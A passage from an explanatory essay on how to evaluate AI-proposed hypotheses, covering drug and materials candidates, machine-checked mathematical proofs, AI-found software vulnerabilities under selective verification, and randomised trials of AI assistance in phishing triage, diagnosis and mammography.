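All the drug results above come from cells or organoids, so a success means that a drug had an effect in a model that simplifies the disease in identifiable ways.

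Guan and colleagues added each drug at the same time as the growth factor that causes scarring, so the experiment tested whether a drug prevents scars from forming. But most patients who need treatment already have scars. The organoids also contained no immune cells, which are important in liver disease. A drug that acts through immune cells could fail in this test and still work in a patient, so the two human choices may have been false negatives.

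Google DeepMind says that vorinostat blocked 91% of a damage response that can drive scarring. The figure refers to changes in how DNA is packaged, but could easily be misread as a 91% reduction in scarring. A drug against the AI's other successful target also prevented scarring, although it reduced the packaging changes by only 43%.

In Robin's case, the comparison between drugs depended on the dose. The team took concentrations from earlier papers, using the highest when there were several, and tested ripasudil at 100 micromolar and Y-27632 at 20. Ripasudil may be the better drug, or it may have done better because the cells got five times as much of it. Ghareeb and colleagues say that a definitive comparison would need other doses and longer exposure. *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2026) reports that the published version adds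 tests in primary human cells. These cells come directly from human tissue and are more realistic than a laboratory cell line, but the tests were still done in a dish.

The reasoning about alerts also applies to laboratory tests of drugs. Suppose one in 100 proposed drugs would help patients, and a lab-dish test passes 80% of the drugs that would help and 40% of those that wouldn't. Passing doubles the odds, so a drug that passes has about a 2% chance of helping patients. The real figures vary by disease and test, but Guan and colleagues note that many drugs for liver fibrosis looked promising in the laboratory and then failed in clinical trials.

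Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release on the Co-Scientist and Robin papers, reports that both teams say their candidates still need preclinical and clinical testing. Three out of five is therefore a hit rate for the first stage of drug development, and nobody yet has a hit rate for treatments.

### Materials that a computer predicted and a robot made

In materials science, a computer can do part of the checking by calculating whether a proposed crystal should be stable or break down into other compounds. This calculation is much cheaper than making the crystal.

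*Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant et al., 2023) describes GNoME, a Google DeepMind system that proposed 2.2 million crystal structures. About 381,000 of them passed the strictest stability test, and other laboratories had independently made 736 of these. This is good evidence that GNoME can predict real materials, but the 736 are not a random sample and make up only about 0.2% of the 381,000.

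In the same year, Szymanski and colleagues described the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Berkeley that mixed powders, heated them, and used software to identify the products. They originally reported making 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days and called the compounds novel. That would be a 71% success rate, with a plausible range of roughly 57% to 82%.

The dispute that followed was about what counts as a success. *Google's latest AI upgrade gives scientists superpowers* (Griffin, 2025) cites a 2024 analysis by Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, which concluded that none of the materials was new. Part of the problem was that the predicted crystals had each metal in its own fixed position, whereas in real samples similar metals often share positions at random. Chemists already knew many of these mixed versions. A mixed crystal can produce an X-ray pattern much like that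 of the predicted one, so software checking for the new material may wrongly report a match.

A confidence interval could not have revealed this, because it accounts for luck in which targets worked but assumes that the laboratory labelled each outcome correctly. If Palgrave is right, the number of new materials falls from 41 to zero without anyone repeating an experiment.

In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) found little evidence that GNoME had proposed compounds that were new, credible and useful. The computer could check stability, which is only one of the things people want from a material.

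### When checking is nearly free

In mathematics, a computer can sometimes check the whole proposal. The Jacobian conjecture, from 1939, concerns maps that use polynomials to turn one list of numbers into another, such as (x, y) → (x + y², y). For any such map, one can calculate the Jacobian determinant, which measures how much the map stretches space near each point. The conjecture was that if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, then another polynomial map reverses the first. In the example, the determinant is 1 everywhere, and the reverse map is (u, v) → (u − v², v).

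By July 2026, mathematicians had a three-dimensional counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a polynomial map found with Anthropic's AI model Fable. The counterexample extends to every higher dimension by adding coordinates that the map leaves unchanged. To check such a counterexample, one multiplies out the polynomials to confirm that the determinant is constant, then shows that the map can't be reversed, for example by finding two different inputs that give the same output. Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that this one was extremely quick to verify and highly unlikely to be found by brute force.

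Unlike in the drug cases, anyone can check the counterexample directly, without a control group, a confidence interval or trust in the system that proposed it. One success is enough because the claim was about a single object.

A proof that something is always true is usually much harder to check, but a computer can verify every step if the proof is written in a language such as Lean. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026), in the newsletter Understanding AI, reported that he had found it with Claude, the company's AI. The proof was 17 million lines long, according to *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the language and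 its library of mathematics. Reading it at one line every ten seconds, for 2,000 hours a year, would take more than 23 years. The communities certified the proof as correct the day after its release, after several independent checks.

Such a checker changes the evaluation so much because it keeps false positives rare. By Bayes' rule, the share of proposals that become false positives is the false positive rate multiplied by the share of proposals that are wrong. If the checker almost never accepts a wrong proof, precision stays close to 100% even when correct proofs are rare. A system that is right once in a million attempts would be worthless to a leukaemia laboratory, but it could be valuable to a mathematician with a fast checker, who would see only the attempt that passed.

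Ranking therefore matters less, because nobody has to choose twenty proposals out of four hundred. Precision before checking mainly affects how much computing is needed. The useful measures are how many problems a system solves, how hard they are, and how much computing each solution takes.

Even in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof or a counterexample, it can't quickly check a conjecture that comes with neither. Such a conjecture may remain open for a century, whether or not it is true. A failed search for a proof is also weak evidence that a statement is false.

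People still have to judge whether the formal statement means what mathematicians think it means. Lean verifies only that a conclusion follows from its definitions and axioms. If somebody had defined the zeta function wrongly, Lean could have accepted a valid proof of a different theorem. A reviewer of the Riemann proof has to read the final statement and the definitions behind it, and check that the proof assumes no extra axioms. This covers a tiny part of the 17 million lines, but it requires someone who knows the subject.

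Correctness also doesn't make a theorem interesting. A system with a perfect checker can produce endless true but trivial statements, and somebody has to decide which are worth reading. Understanding a proof takes further work. Five days after the first release, a 76,000-line version of the Riemann proof appeared, and the mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed it by computer in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). At ten seconds a line, a mathematician could read this version in about five working weeks.

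## What can be concluded when most hypotheses are never checked?

A computer checked every line of the Riemann proof. Most fields have no such checker, so people investigate some of an AI system's hypotheses and never learn whether the others were true. Under this *selective verification*, outcomes are known only for the hypotheses that somebody chose to check.

Precision calculated from the checked hypotheses describes only those hypotheses. If people chose the most promising ones to check, it will be too high for the list as a whole. Recall usually can't be calculated, because it depends on true cases that the system never proposed, and hardly anyone looks for those. For example, a scanner that finds 50 real flaws in a program has a recall of 91% if the program contains 55 flaws and 10% if it contains 500, and usually nobody knows the total.

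### Cancer scans and loans

Medical researchers met this problem when evaluating screening tests, because doctors rarely order a biopsy after a normal scan. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give the example of 500 people scanned for cancer. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, which finds disease in 50. Of the 400 with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy, which finds disease in 5.

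Among people who had a biopsy, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, a recall of 91%. But 360 people with normal scans never had a biopsy, and some of them probably had cancer. An estimate that allows for them puts recall at 57%. The false positive rate is also too high when only people who had a biopsy are counted, at 42% compared with a corrected 9%.

Medical researchers call this *partial verification bias*, and Begg and Greenes published the standard correction in 1983. Researchers often overlook the bias. According to *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy*, Greenes and Begg found it, unrecognised, in 26% of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980, and another review found it in 54% of 112 studies in major journals.

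Lenders have a version of the problem that is harder to correct. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues named it the *selective labels problem* in 2017, and *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) explains it with small loans. A lender sees repayments only on the loans its officers approved. The repayment record can therefore show whether an AI would have been right to refuse one of those loans, but not whether it would have been right to approve an applicant the officers refused.

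Evaluators can't simply fill in the missing information from similar applicants, because loan officers may act on things they never write down. Two applicants may look identical on paper but differ in a way that led an officer to refuse one of them. Similarly, a security analyst may close an alert because something about it looked familiar, without recording that reason.

D'Amour describes a method by Ben-Michael and colleagues that avoids guessing whether borrowers with unknown outcomes would repay. It calculates the result twice, once assuming they would all repay and once assuming they would all default, and reports the range. The range is wide when the AI would approve many people whom the officers refused. A randomised trial that gives some applications to officers with AI advice and others to officers without it can narrow the range, because the two groups approve different people and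 so reveal different outcomes.

### Anthropic's 37,966 candidates

Software flaws show how wide such a range can be. Anthropic uses its Claude models to look for vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker could exploit, in open-source programs. It pays outside security firms to check the findings and reports them to the programs' *maintainers*, the people who look after the code. On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) gave these totals for 2 November 2026:

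| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates that Claude produced | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

The firms confirmed 94.2% of the candidates they reviewed, but the other 31,590 had no such review. If all of those were false, 6,009 of the 37,966 candidates (16%) would be true. If all of them were true, the share would be 99%. Neither extreme is believable, but any share in between is consistent with these counts alone.

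A row in the table is not always a subset of the row above it. Only 1,862 of the 5,087 reports went through the firms. Anthropic sent the other 3,225 straight to maintainers, some of whom had asked for unchecked findings, and it warns that these may include false positives. Thousands of confirmed findings had not gone to maintainers, partly because Anthropic and its partners lack the capacity to report them all.

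Anthropic also warns about the 94.2%. The firms prioritize critical- and high-severity findings, so the reviewed findings are not a random sample, and a firm can wrongly confirm or reject a finding. Anthropic calls the number of patches a more reliable, though slow, measure of impact. The 629 patches are about 12% of the reports, but 12% is not an estimate of how many reports were true, because a maintainer may need months to fix a real flaw.

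By May, firms had reviewed 1,900 of 23,019 candidates and confirmed 90.8% of those reviewed. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that Echo, a software supply-chain company, warned at the time that the 1,900 were unlikely to be a random sample and that the rate might describe only the best candidates.

The later figures are a weak test of that idea. Between May and November the firms reviewed another 4,476 findings and confirmed 4,283, or 96%. If they had started with the best candidates and worked down a fixed list, the confirmation rate should have fallen. But Claude added almost 15,000 new candidates in those months, so the firms may never have got far below the top of the list.

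Bruce Schneier, a security researcher, and David Lie raised a related objection in April, before the dashboard existed. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, published on Schneier on Security, they argued that outsiders couldn't tell whether Anthropic's published examples were representative without knowing how often the model's unfiltered output was wrong. They also cited researchers who tested similar models and found that an AI that catches nearly every real bug also reports plausible flaws in code that is already fixed. The dashboard partly answers this objection, because outside firms have now checked thousands of findings, but the error rate of the unfiltered output is still unknown.

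*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck, is harsher. Garrity examined Anthropic's public ledger of 7,349 findings that the company has reported or plans to report, and counted 1,654 duplicates, 419 withdrawn findings and 217 fixed ones. He asks how the confirmed share could have risen to 94.2% while duplicates and withdrawals increased, and he takes the duplicates as a sign that other people are finding and fixing the flaws first.

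That reading of the duplicates seems to be mistaken. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), a ledger entry becomes a duplicate when it turns out to be the same bug as another of the company's own findings. Duplicates also count as true positives by definition, so they don't contradict the 94.2%. But they suggest that the 6,009 confirmed findings represent fewer separate flaws, and that people have checked some flaws twice.

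Garrity's count of fixes is harder to reconcile with the dashboard's. He found 217 in the ledger, while the dashboard showed 629 patches. Poireault (2026) asked Anthropic about Garrity's criticisms but had no reply by publication (*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*).

### Who decides what is true

In October 2026 Anthropic started OSS Scanner, a service that sends participating projects reports that no person has reviewed (Anthropic, *OSS Scanner*). One participant was curl, a widely used program for transferring data over the internet. On 5 November its maintainers received a single email listing 45 suspected vulnerabilities, of which Claude had rated one as medium severity and 44 as low.

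Daniel Stenberg, one of the maintainers, published the outcome in *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026). The team accepted five findings as vulnerabilities, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs that don't endanger security, and three were not bugs. The last recommended replacing correct code with a version that would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about.

Nobody selected which of the 45 to check, so this is a complete result for one list. But its precision still depends on what the reader wants to count:

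| What counts as true | Findings | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| A vulnerability, by curl's standard | 5 of 45 | 11% |
| Any real fault in the code | 41 of 45 | 91% |

Given chance variation alone, the true rate behind curl's 11% could be anywhere from about 4% to 24%. Changing the definition moves the figure by 80 percentage points, and a larger sample would not reduce that gap. Stenberg's assessment reflects the figures under both definitions. He thinks the reports are high quality but that the AI is "way too eager to call them vulnerabilities".

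The 94.2% on the dashboard is closer to the second definition than to the first. It includes flaws that somebody had already reported, and real bugs that a maintainer is unlikely to fix, for example because they lie outside what the project tries to defend against. Many of curl's 36 ordinary bugs might have passed such a test. A team can reasonably count 41 successes if it wants cleaner code, but if it wants to know how many holes an attacker could use, it should count five, and it had to read nine reports for each.

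Severity also matters when comparing results. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers*, reports that penetration testers, who break into systems to test their security, judged 97 findings rated high or critical from an early version of the scanner. They found that 85 met Anthropic's criteria for disclosure, 11 were real but duplicated known issues or other findings, and one was invalid. This is far better than curl's 11%, but curl's list contained no findings rated high or critical, and different people judged it by a different standard.

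Maintainers often know things that an outside tester doesn't. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, reported a critical flaw in Temporal Server, which runs automated workflows. The maintainers scored it 2.3 out of 10, because an attacker would already need a privileged internal credential to exploit it. The model also rated a flaw in the storage program MinIO as critical, while an outside firm rated it high and the maintainers rated it medium. Help Net Security reports that among 27 of the model's findings with entries in the public vulnerability catalogue, 14 had the wrong severity, and 13 of those were too high. Only one of eight critical ratings was correct.

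Even one team's standard can change. The curl project has been raising its requirements for a low-severity vulnerability, so it might have accepted more of the same 45 reports a year earlier. VulnCheck's interim count on 9 November was six accepted findings out of 34, but Stenberg's final count was five out of 45, so the team apparently also reversed at least one acceptance.

Using different judges for different hypotheses can distort a result even if somebody checks every hypothesis. Medical researchers call this *differential verification*. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that a test looks more accurate than it is when people with positive results get a better reference test than people with negative ones. If outside firms judge the severe findings and maintainers judge the mild ones, the difference between the two precision figures will partly reflect the difference in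 judges. An evaluator has to fix one definition of a correct finding, and ideally one set of judges, before trying any statistical remedy.

### Auditing a random sample of the rest

The simplest remedy is to check some of the unchecked hypotheses, chosen at random. For the dashboard, someone would list the 31,590 unreviewed candidates, pick 300 with a random number generator, and send them to the firms with the usual instructions. If a share p of the n sampled findings prove true, the margin of error is about:

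1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With n = 300, the margin of error is largest when p is 50%, at just under 6 percentage points. Suppose the firms confirmed 240 of the 300. Then about 80% of the unreviewed candidates, or roughly 25,300, would be true, give or take 4.5 percentage points. Adding the 6,009 already confirmed would bring the true share of the whole list to about 82%, with a plausible range of 79% to 86%. Before the audit, the range was 16% to 99%. The audit would add less than 5% to the work the firms have already done.

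The margin of error depends on the size of the sample and barely on the size of the list, so a sample of 300 would work almost as well for a million candidates. Halving the margin takes four times as many checks.

An audit can also show what a filter discards. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six open-source projects. Testing all 99 would measure the precision of the reports that were kept. Estimating how many real flaws the filter removed would require checking a random sample of the discarded findings.

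The method assumes that the sample is random and that the auditors reach the right verdict on every item. Skipping difficult items breaks the first assumption. If the firms gave up on 30 of the 300, those 30 could all be true or all be false, which adds 10 percentage points of uncertainty to the result.

Audits work badly when true cases are very rare. At the supercomputing centre, only about one alert in 10,000 came from a successful attack, so an audit of 300 closed alerts would have a 97% chance of finding no attacks. Finding none in 300 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1%, which on the centre's quietest day would mean 240 successful attacks. To get a useful result, the analysts would need to check tens of thousands of alerts or look for attacks in some other way.

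### Weighting each check

Even if the hypotheses already checked were not picked at random, an evaluator can still use the results if they know how likely each hypothesis was to be checked. The evaluator weights each checked hypothesis by one divided by its chance of being checked, so that it also represents unchecked ones. Statisticians call this *inverse probability weighting*.

Suppose a scanner produces 1,000 findings, of which it rates 200 severe and 800 mild. Reviewers check half of the severe ones and one in twenty of the mild ones:

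| | Severe | Mild |
|---|---|---|
| Findings | 200 | 800 |
| Checked | 100 | 40 |
| True | 90 | 20 |
| Weight of each | 2 | 20 |
| Estimated true in total | 180 | 400 |

Of the 140 checked findings, 110 were true, or 79%. The weighted estimate is 580 out of 1,000, or 58%. The unweighted figure is too high because the reviewers spent most of their time on the severe findings, which were more often true.

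This depends on the weights being right. If the reviewers also had an unrecorded preference for findings with a working demonstration of the attack, the 100 severe findings they checked would be better than the 100 they skipped. Anthropic's dashboard lets readers filter its counts by severity, so an outsider could attempt a rough calculation of this kind, but it doesn't show how the firms chose among findings of equal severity.

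Every hypothesis must also have had some chance of being checked. If the reviewers had ignored the mild findings, no weighting could have made the severe ones represent the mild ones. Very small chances are also a problem, because a few lucky results can shift the estimate. Each checked mild finding in the example counts for 20, so the estimate would have risen by four points if 22 of the 40 had happened to be true.

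### The Begg–Greenes correction

Begg and Greenes applied similar reasoning to recall. Their method divides people by test result, works out how common the disease was among those whom doctors checked in each group, and assumes that it was equally common among the rest. In the example of the cancer scan, it gives:

| | Abnormal scan | Normal scan |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 400 |
| Had a biopsy | 75 | 40 |
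| Had cancer | 50 | 5 |
| Share with cancer | 67% | 12.5% |
| Estimated cancers in the group | 67 | 50 |

The estimated total is 117 cancers, of which the scan caught 67, so recall is 57%. Precision is 67% with or without the correction, because people with abnormal scans who had a biopsy are taken to represent those who didn't.

The method assumes that, among people with the same scan result, those who had a biopsy are as likely to have cancer as those who didn't. That would be false if the 40 people with normal scans had biopsies because a doctor felt a lump. Cancer would then be more common among them than among the other 360, so the method would overestimate the number of missed cancers and underestimate recall. If the extra information is on record, evaluators can group people by it as well as by scan result. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* extends the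 method to three screening tests at once. Unrecorded information, like the loan officers' private reasons, remains a problem.

Even when the assumption holds, the correction can fail if the checks find very few misses. Each cancer that the biopsies find among people with normal scans counts as ten. Finding two instead of five would raise the estimated recall from 57% to 77%, and finding none would raise it to 100%. Cronin and Vickers cite a real study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected recall of 100% because it found no misses. A single miss would have cut the figure to 70%.

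In simulated screening studies of 5,000 people, one in ten had the definitive test. The screening test's true AUROC was 0.75, but the corrected estimates mostly fell between 0.58 and 0.86. These estimates were about as uncertain as those from a study of 100 people who all had the definitive test.

Sepsis alerts would have the same problem. In the table from Tuttle and colleagues, about 1.5% of the patients without an alert had sepsis. If a hospital didn't know this and examined 300 of those patients at random, it would find about four with sepsis on average, but by chance it might find as few as one or as many as nine. Its estimate of recall could then be anywhere from 88% down to 44%, although the actual recall was 62%.

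The method would be even harder to apply to software, because people would have to search for vulnerabilities in code that Claude had not flagged, and they might search hundreds of files without finding one.

### Planting known cases

Evaluators can avoid that search by planting known flaws in a program and counting how many the system finds. If it finds 40 of 50, its recall is about 80%, with a plausible range of 66% to 90%. Planting wrong AI answers to see whether people catch them is a separate technique that tests the people.

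The result also gives an estimate of how many real flaws remain. If the same scan finds 600 real flaws and recall is 80%, the program contains about 750, so the system missed about 150.

This calculation assumes that the planted flaws are as hard to find as the real ones. People tend to plant types of flaws they already understand, and a system may find those more easily. If its recall on real flaws were only 40%, the program would contain about 1,500, and the system would have missed 900. The test would not detect this, because recall on the planted flaws would still be 80%.

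Old vulnerabilities put back into the code are more realistic, but a language model's training data may include descriptions of them. They are also limited to flaws that somebody managed to find, as are benchmarks built from known vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that language models found under 20% of the vulnerabilities in one such benchmark, CyberGym, at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026. This is strong evidence of progress, but it doesn't show what share of the undiscovered flaws in a maintainer's own program a scan will find.

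In security operations, a friendly team can stage attacks and see which ones raise alerts. The supercomputing centre got a similar check without staging anything, because it found four real attacks without help from its network alerts. Hospitals can't stage cases of sepsis, and running a model on old records would not reveal the cases that doctors missed at the time.

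## Do people find more with AI hypotheses than without them?

Audits and planted flaws measure how good a system's hypotheses are, but not how much more people find with them. Researchers can measure that directly in a randomised trial, where chance decides who works with the AI. In most trials so far, people found more with an AI than on their own, though often less than the AI would have found by itself.

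The best trials come from security and medicine. In science, a widely cited 2024 paper by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student at MIT, reported that AI helped scientists in a company's laboratory discover many more materials. MIT disavowed the paper in May 2025, so its results don't count as evidence.

### Microsoft's phishing trial

Many companies ask employees to report suspicious emails, most of which turn out to be harmless. Microsoft sells an AI agent that sorts them. In Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, 167 professional security analysts from outside the company each classified 25 reported emails as malicious or not, using screenshots, the emails' text and lists of their links. Chance placed each analyst in one of three groups:

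| Group | Analysts | Order of the emails | Agent's verdicts and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 52 | Random | Hidden |
| Blind | 59 | Emails the agent judged malicious came first | Hidden |
| Aware | 56 | Emails the agent judged malicious came first | Shown |

The blind group did not know that an AI had ordered their emails.

The emails came from a set of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported, 11 of them malicious. The agent had classified all 93 correctly, so Bono planted mistakes, called *seeded errors*, to see how analysts would react. For a phishing email that imitated Microsoft 365, for example, the analysts saw a "not malicious" verdict paired with the agent's explanation of a genuine Microsoft 365 email. Each analyst's 25 emails included one malicious email that the agent appeared to have cleared and one harmless email that it appeared to have flagged. The agent therefore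 appeared to catch four of the five malicious emails (80% recall), and four of its five malicious verdicts were right (80% precision). Both figures are close to what Microsoft has measured on large samples.

The headline result is that analysts with the agent found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. Nobody in the trial worked at that rate. Microsoft's product closes the emails that it judges harmless, so analysts never see them, but the analysts in the trial classified all 25. Bono calculated what the aware group would have achieved if they had seen only the flagged emails, and compared it with the control group's actual work. The two rates are:

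control group: p × r / t

aware group: π × c / t′

Here p is the share of emails that are malicious, r is the share of malicious emails that the control group recognised, and t is their average time per email. For the aware group, π is the agent's precision, c is the share of correctly flagged emails that the analysts confirmed, and t′ is their average time per flagged email.

When 11.8% of emails are malicious, as in the original 93, a control analyst opens about 8.5 emails for every malicious one. An analyst with a perfect agent opens only malicious ones. The gain is smaller than 8.5 partly because the aware analysts took longer over each malicious email, at 2.8 minutes against 1.9. (The study labels these times as seconds, but they match its totals only if they are minutes.) The result changes with the assumptions:

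| Share of emails that are malicious | Agent's precision and recall | Gain in malicious emails found per minute |
|---|---|---|
| 11.8% | 100% | 6.5 times |
| 11.8% | 80% | 5.0 times |
| 20% | 100% | 4.0 times |
| 20% | 80% | 3.1 times |

The 6.5 assumes the agent never makes a mistake, because it made none on 93 emails. The second row uses the accuracy Microsoft has measured on larger samples, so 5.0 is probably the fairer headline figure, and it is still a very large gain.

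Bono repeated the calculation for the blind group to separate the effect of the filter from the effect of the advice. About 83% of the gain came from leaving out emails the agent judged harmless, and about 17% came from seeing its verdicts and reasons. So most of the benefit came from directing people's time, which is also how a good ranking raises yield at capacity.

Finds per minute do not account for malicious emails that the agent wrongly closes. If the agent catches 80% of malicious emails and analysts confirm 88% of those, they find 70% of the total, compared with 79% in the control group. After Bono adjusted for the analysts' experience, the gap shrank to 4 percentage points and was not statistically significant. This is weak evidence that recall did not fall, because the reported p-value implies a plausible range from about 15 points worse to about 8 points better, which is wider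 than the study's suggested acceptable band of 3 points either way.

Bono recommends letting the agent close the emails it judges harmless, because analysts who saw its verdicts rarely disagreed with them. These analysts missed 46% of the malicious emails that the agent had cleared (about 26 of 56), while the control group, who saw no verdicts, missed 17% (about 9 of 52). But the analysts who saw the verdicts still caught just over half of the agent's misses, which would raise recall from 70% to about 81%. In the trial, each of them would have spent about 36 minutes on the 20 cleared emails and found half a phishing email on average. A company that had suffered a serious breach might think that a good use of time.

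The agent's false alarms had less influence. The aware group accepted them 54% of the time, while 48% of the control group made the same mistake unprompted, a difference that chance could easily explain. The control group also called about 35% of the ordinary harmless emails malicious, which is poor for professionals. The pay may have encouraged this. Analysts earned four points for recognising a malicious email and one for recognising a harmless one, so calling an email malicious earned more points on average whenever the probability that it was malicious was above 20%, which was also the share of malicious emails in the queue.

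Bono works for Microsoft, which sells the agent. The study also dropped 13 responses with scores below 40%, four from the control group, six from the blind group and three from the aware group. Dropping people for low scores is risky when the score is the outcome, but the numbers dropped are too similar across groups to explain a fivefold gain. A bigger concern is that the trial had only 11 different malicious emails, so the results may depend on how difficult those were.

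### Without a control group

Few security operations centers would let researchers withhold a tool from half of their analysts. Banstola and colleagues compared their agent with manual work by triaging each of eight tickets both ways, half of them manually first and half with the agent first. When they worked manually first, the average time fell from 15.9 minutes to 6.9 with the agent. When they used the agent first, it took 10.0 minutes, and the manual work afterwards took 10.4. Much of the apparent gain therefore came from having already seen the ticket. On first attempts alone, the agent saved about 37% of the time, based on four tickets for each method.

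The team then studied a different group, experienced analysts in a university SOC, who could use the agent on live tickets for four months (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026, *It is Not Yet Another Tool*). When the analysts used the agent on a ticket, they reused its output in more than 90% of the closing reports, and the heaviest users saved an estimated 30% to 50% of their time. The estimate relies on the analysts' own reports of how long the manual work takes, and they chose which tickets to give the agent. Neither figure measures whether they reached the right verdict.

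### Difficult diagnoses

A doctor's *differential diagnosis* is a ranked list of conditions that might explain a patient's illness, so each entry is a hypothesis. *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* (McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AMIE, a Google language model trained for medical reasoning, improves these lists. Twenty generalist doctors, all certified in internal medicine, read 302 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Two doctors read each case, and each first wrote a list without help. One then revised their own list with search engines and medical references, while the other could also use AMIE. Specialists in the relevant fields, who knew the final diagnosis, judged the lists.

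| | Correct diagnosis in the top ten | Correct diagnosis first |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors alone | 33.6% | 15.9% |
| Doctors with search | 44.5% | 24.3% |
| Doctors with AMIE | 51.8% | 25.2% |
| AMIE alone | 59.1% | 29.2% |

With AMIE, doctors added the correct diagnosis to their lists in 73 cases and dropped it in 11, a net gain of 21 percentage points. With search, doctors added it in 37 cases and dropped it in 12, a net gain of 8 points. AMIE's advantage over search was larger than the table suggests, because the doctors who received it started from a lower score. But that advantage almost disappears in the last column, so AMIE mainly helped doctors think of the right diagnosis and did little more than search to help them put it first.

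The doctors with AMIE still did worse than AMIE alone. In interviews, they described discarding suggestions that they thought were wrong or irrelevant. McDuff and colleagues found that doctors anchored on their first lists. The study may have encouraged this by having them write those lists before they saw AMIE's. Some doctors' follow-up questions led AMIE towards wrong conclusions, and doctors wanted the model to tell them when it was unsure. Differences in list length don't explain the gap. When McDuff and colleagues cut AMIE's list to the length of the doctor's own list for each case, it still contained the correct diagnosis 59.4% of the time.

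These cases are puzzles that a specialist should be able to solve from the clues given, so the percentages don't apply to ordinary patients. AMIE may have seen some of the published cases in training, but it scored 55.4% on the 56 cases that had no overlap with its training data, only slightly below its overall score. AMIE was built on PaLM 2, a model from 2023. Newer models would probably do better alone, but it is harder to predict whether doctors using them would improve as much. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) cites an earlier randomised study in which GPT-4 did well alone but did not significantly improve doctors' reasoning.

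Their own trial is closer to a real consultation. Thirteen family doctors in Madrid held 260 spoken consultations with patients played by a language model from written cases. In 140 of them, chosen at random, an AI assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses and questions to ask. After each consultation, the doctor submitted up to three diagnoses, and at least one was correct in 75% of the assisted consultations and 65% of the others. After adjustment for differences between doctors and cases, the gain was 12 percentage points, with a plausible range of 3 to 23. The doctor's first diagnosis was correct slightly more often with the AI, but chance could explain the difference. Assisted consultations took about 11% longer.

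The assistant also ran silently during the unassisted consultations, which made it possible to measure the effect of its mistakes. When its leading suggestion was wrong, assisted doctors put the same wrong diagnosis first in 29 of 51 consultations (57%). Doctors who never saw the suggestion made the same mistake in 19 of 47 (40%), presumably because the cases were misleading. The 17-point difference might be due to the AI or to chance.

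The assisted doctors did 44 points better than the unassisted doctors on the hardest quarter of cases and 8 points worse on the easiest quarter. This difference may partly result from how Cusacovich and colleagues sorted the cases. They counted a case as hard if the unassisted doctors had done badly on it. Some of those doctors will have been unlucky, so assisted doctors would look better on the same cases even if the AI had no effect. On the easiest cases, the unassisted doctors had done so well that the assisted doctors could hardly improve on them.

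The doctors in the trial could not consult references, with or without the AI, so the gain over a doctor who can look things up would probably be smaller. One of the three authors works for Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

### Reading mammograms

Trials in breast screening are far larger. In Sweden's screening programme, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard reading or to reading with AI support. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

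*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, reports that radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and did 44% less reading. But finding more cancers is not always a benefit, because some would never have caused harm. Researchers therefore wanted to know whether the AI also reduced *interval cancers*, which screening misses and which are found before the next screening or within two years of the last one.

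Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, report 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (plausible range 0.65 to 1.18). The trial aimed to show that the AI-supported rate was at most 20% higher than the standard one, and narrowly did. It did not show that the AI reduced interval cancers, although the AI-supported group also had fewer large ones (38 against 48).

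Recall was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without it, and 98.5% of women without cancer were correctly cleared in both groups. The difference in recall could overstate the benefit. Recall here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers (those diagnosed between screening rounds), so finding more harmless cancers would also raise it. Per 1,000 women, the AI-supported group had 1.4 more cancers found at screening but only 0.2 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers would otherwise have been found later or never. The panel thinks the benefit is real because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. If radiologists with AI support are finding cancers earlier, they should find fewer at the next round of screening.

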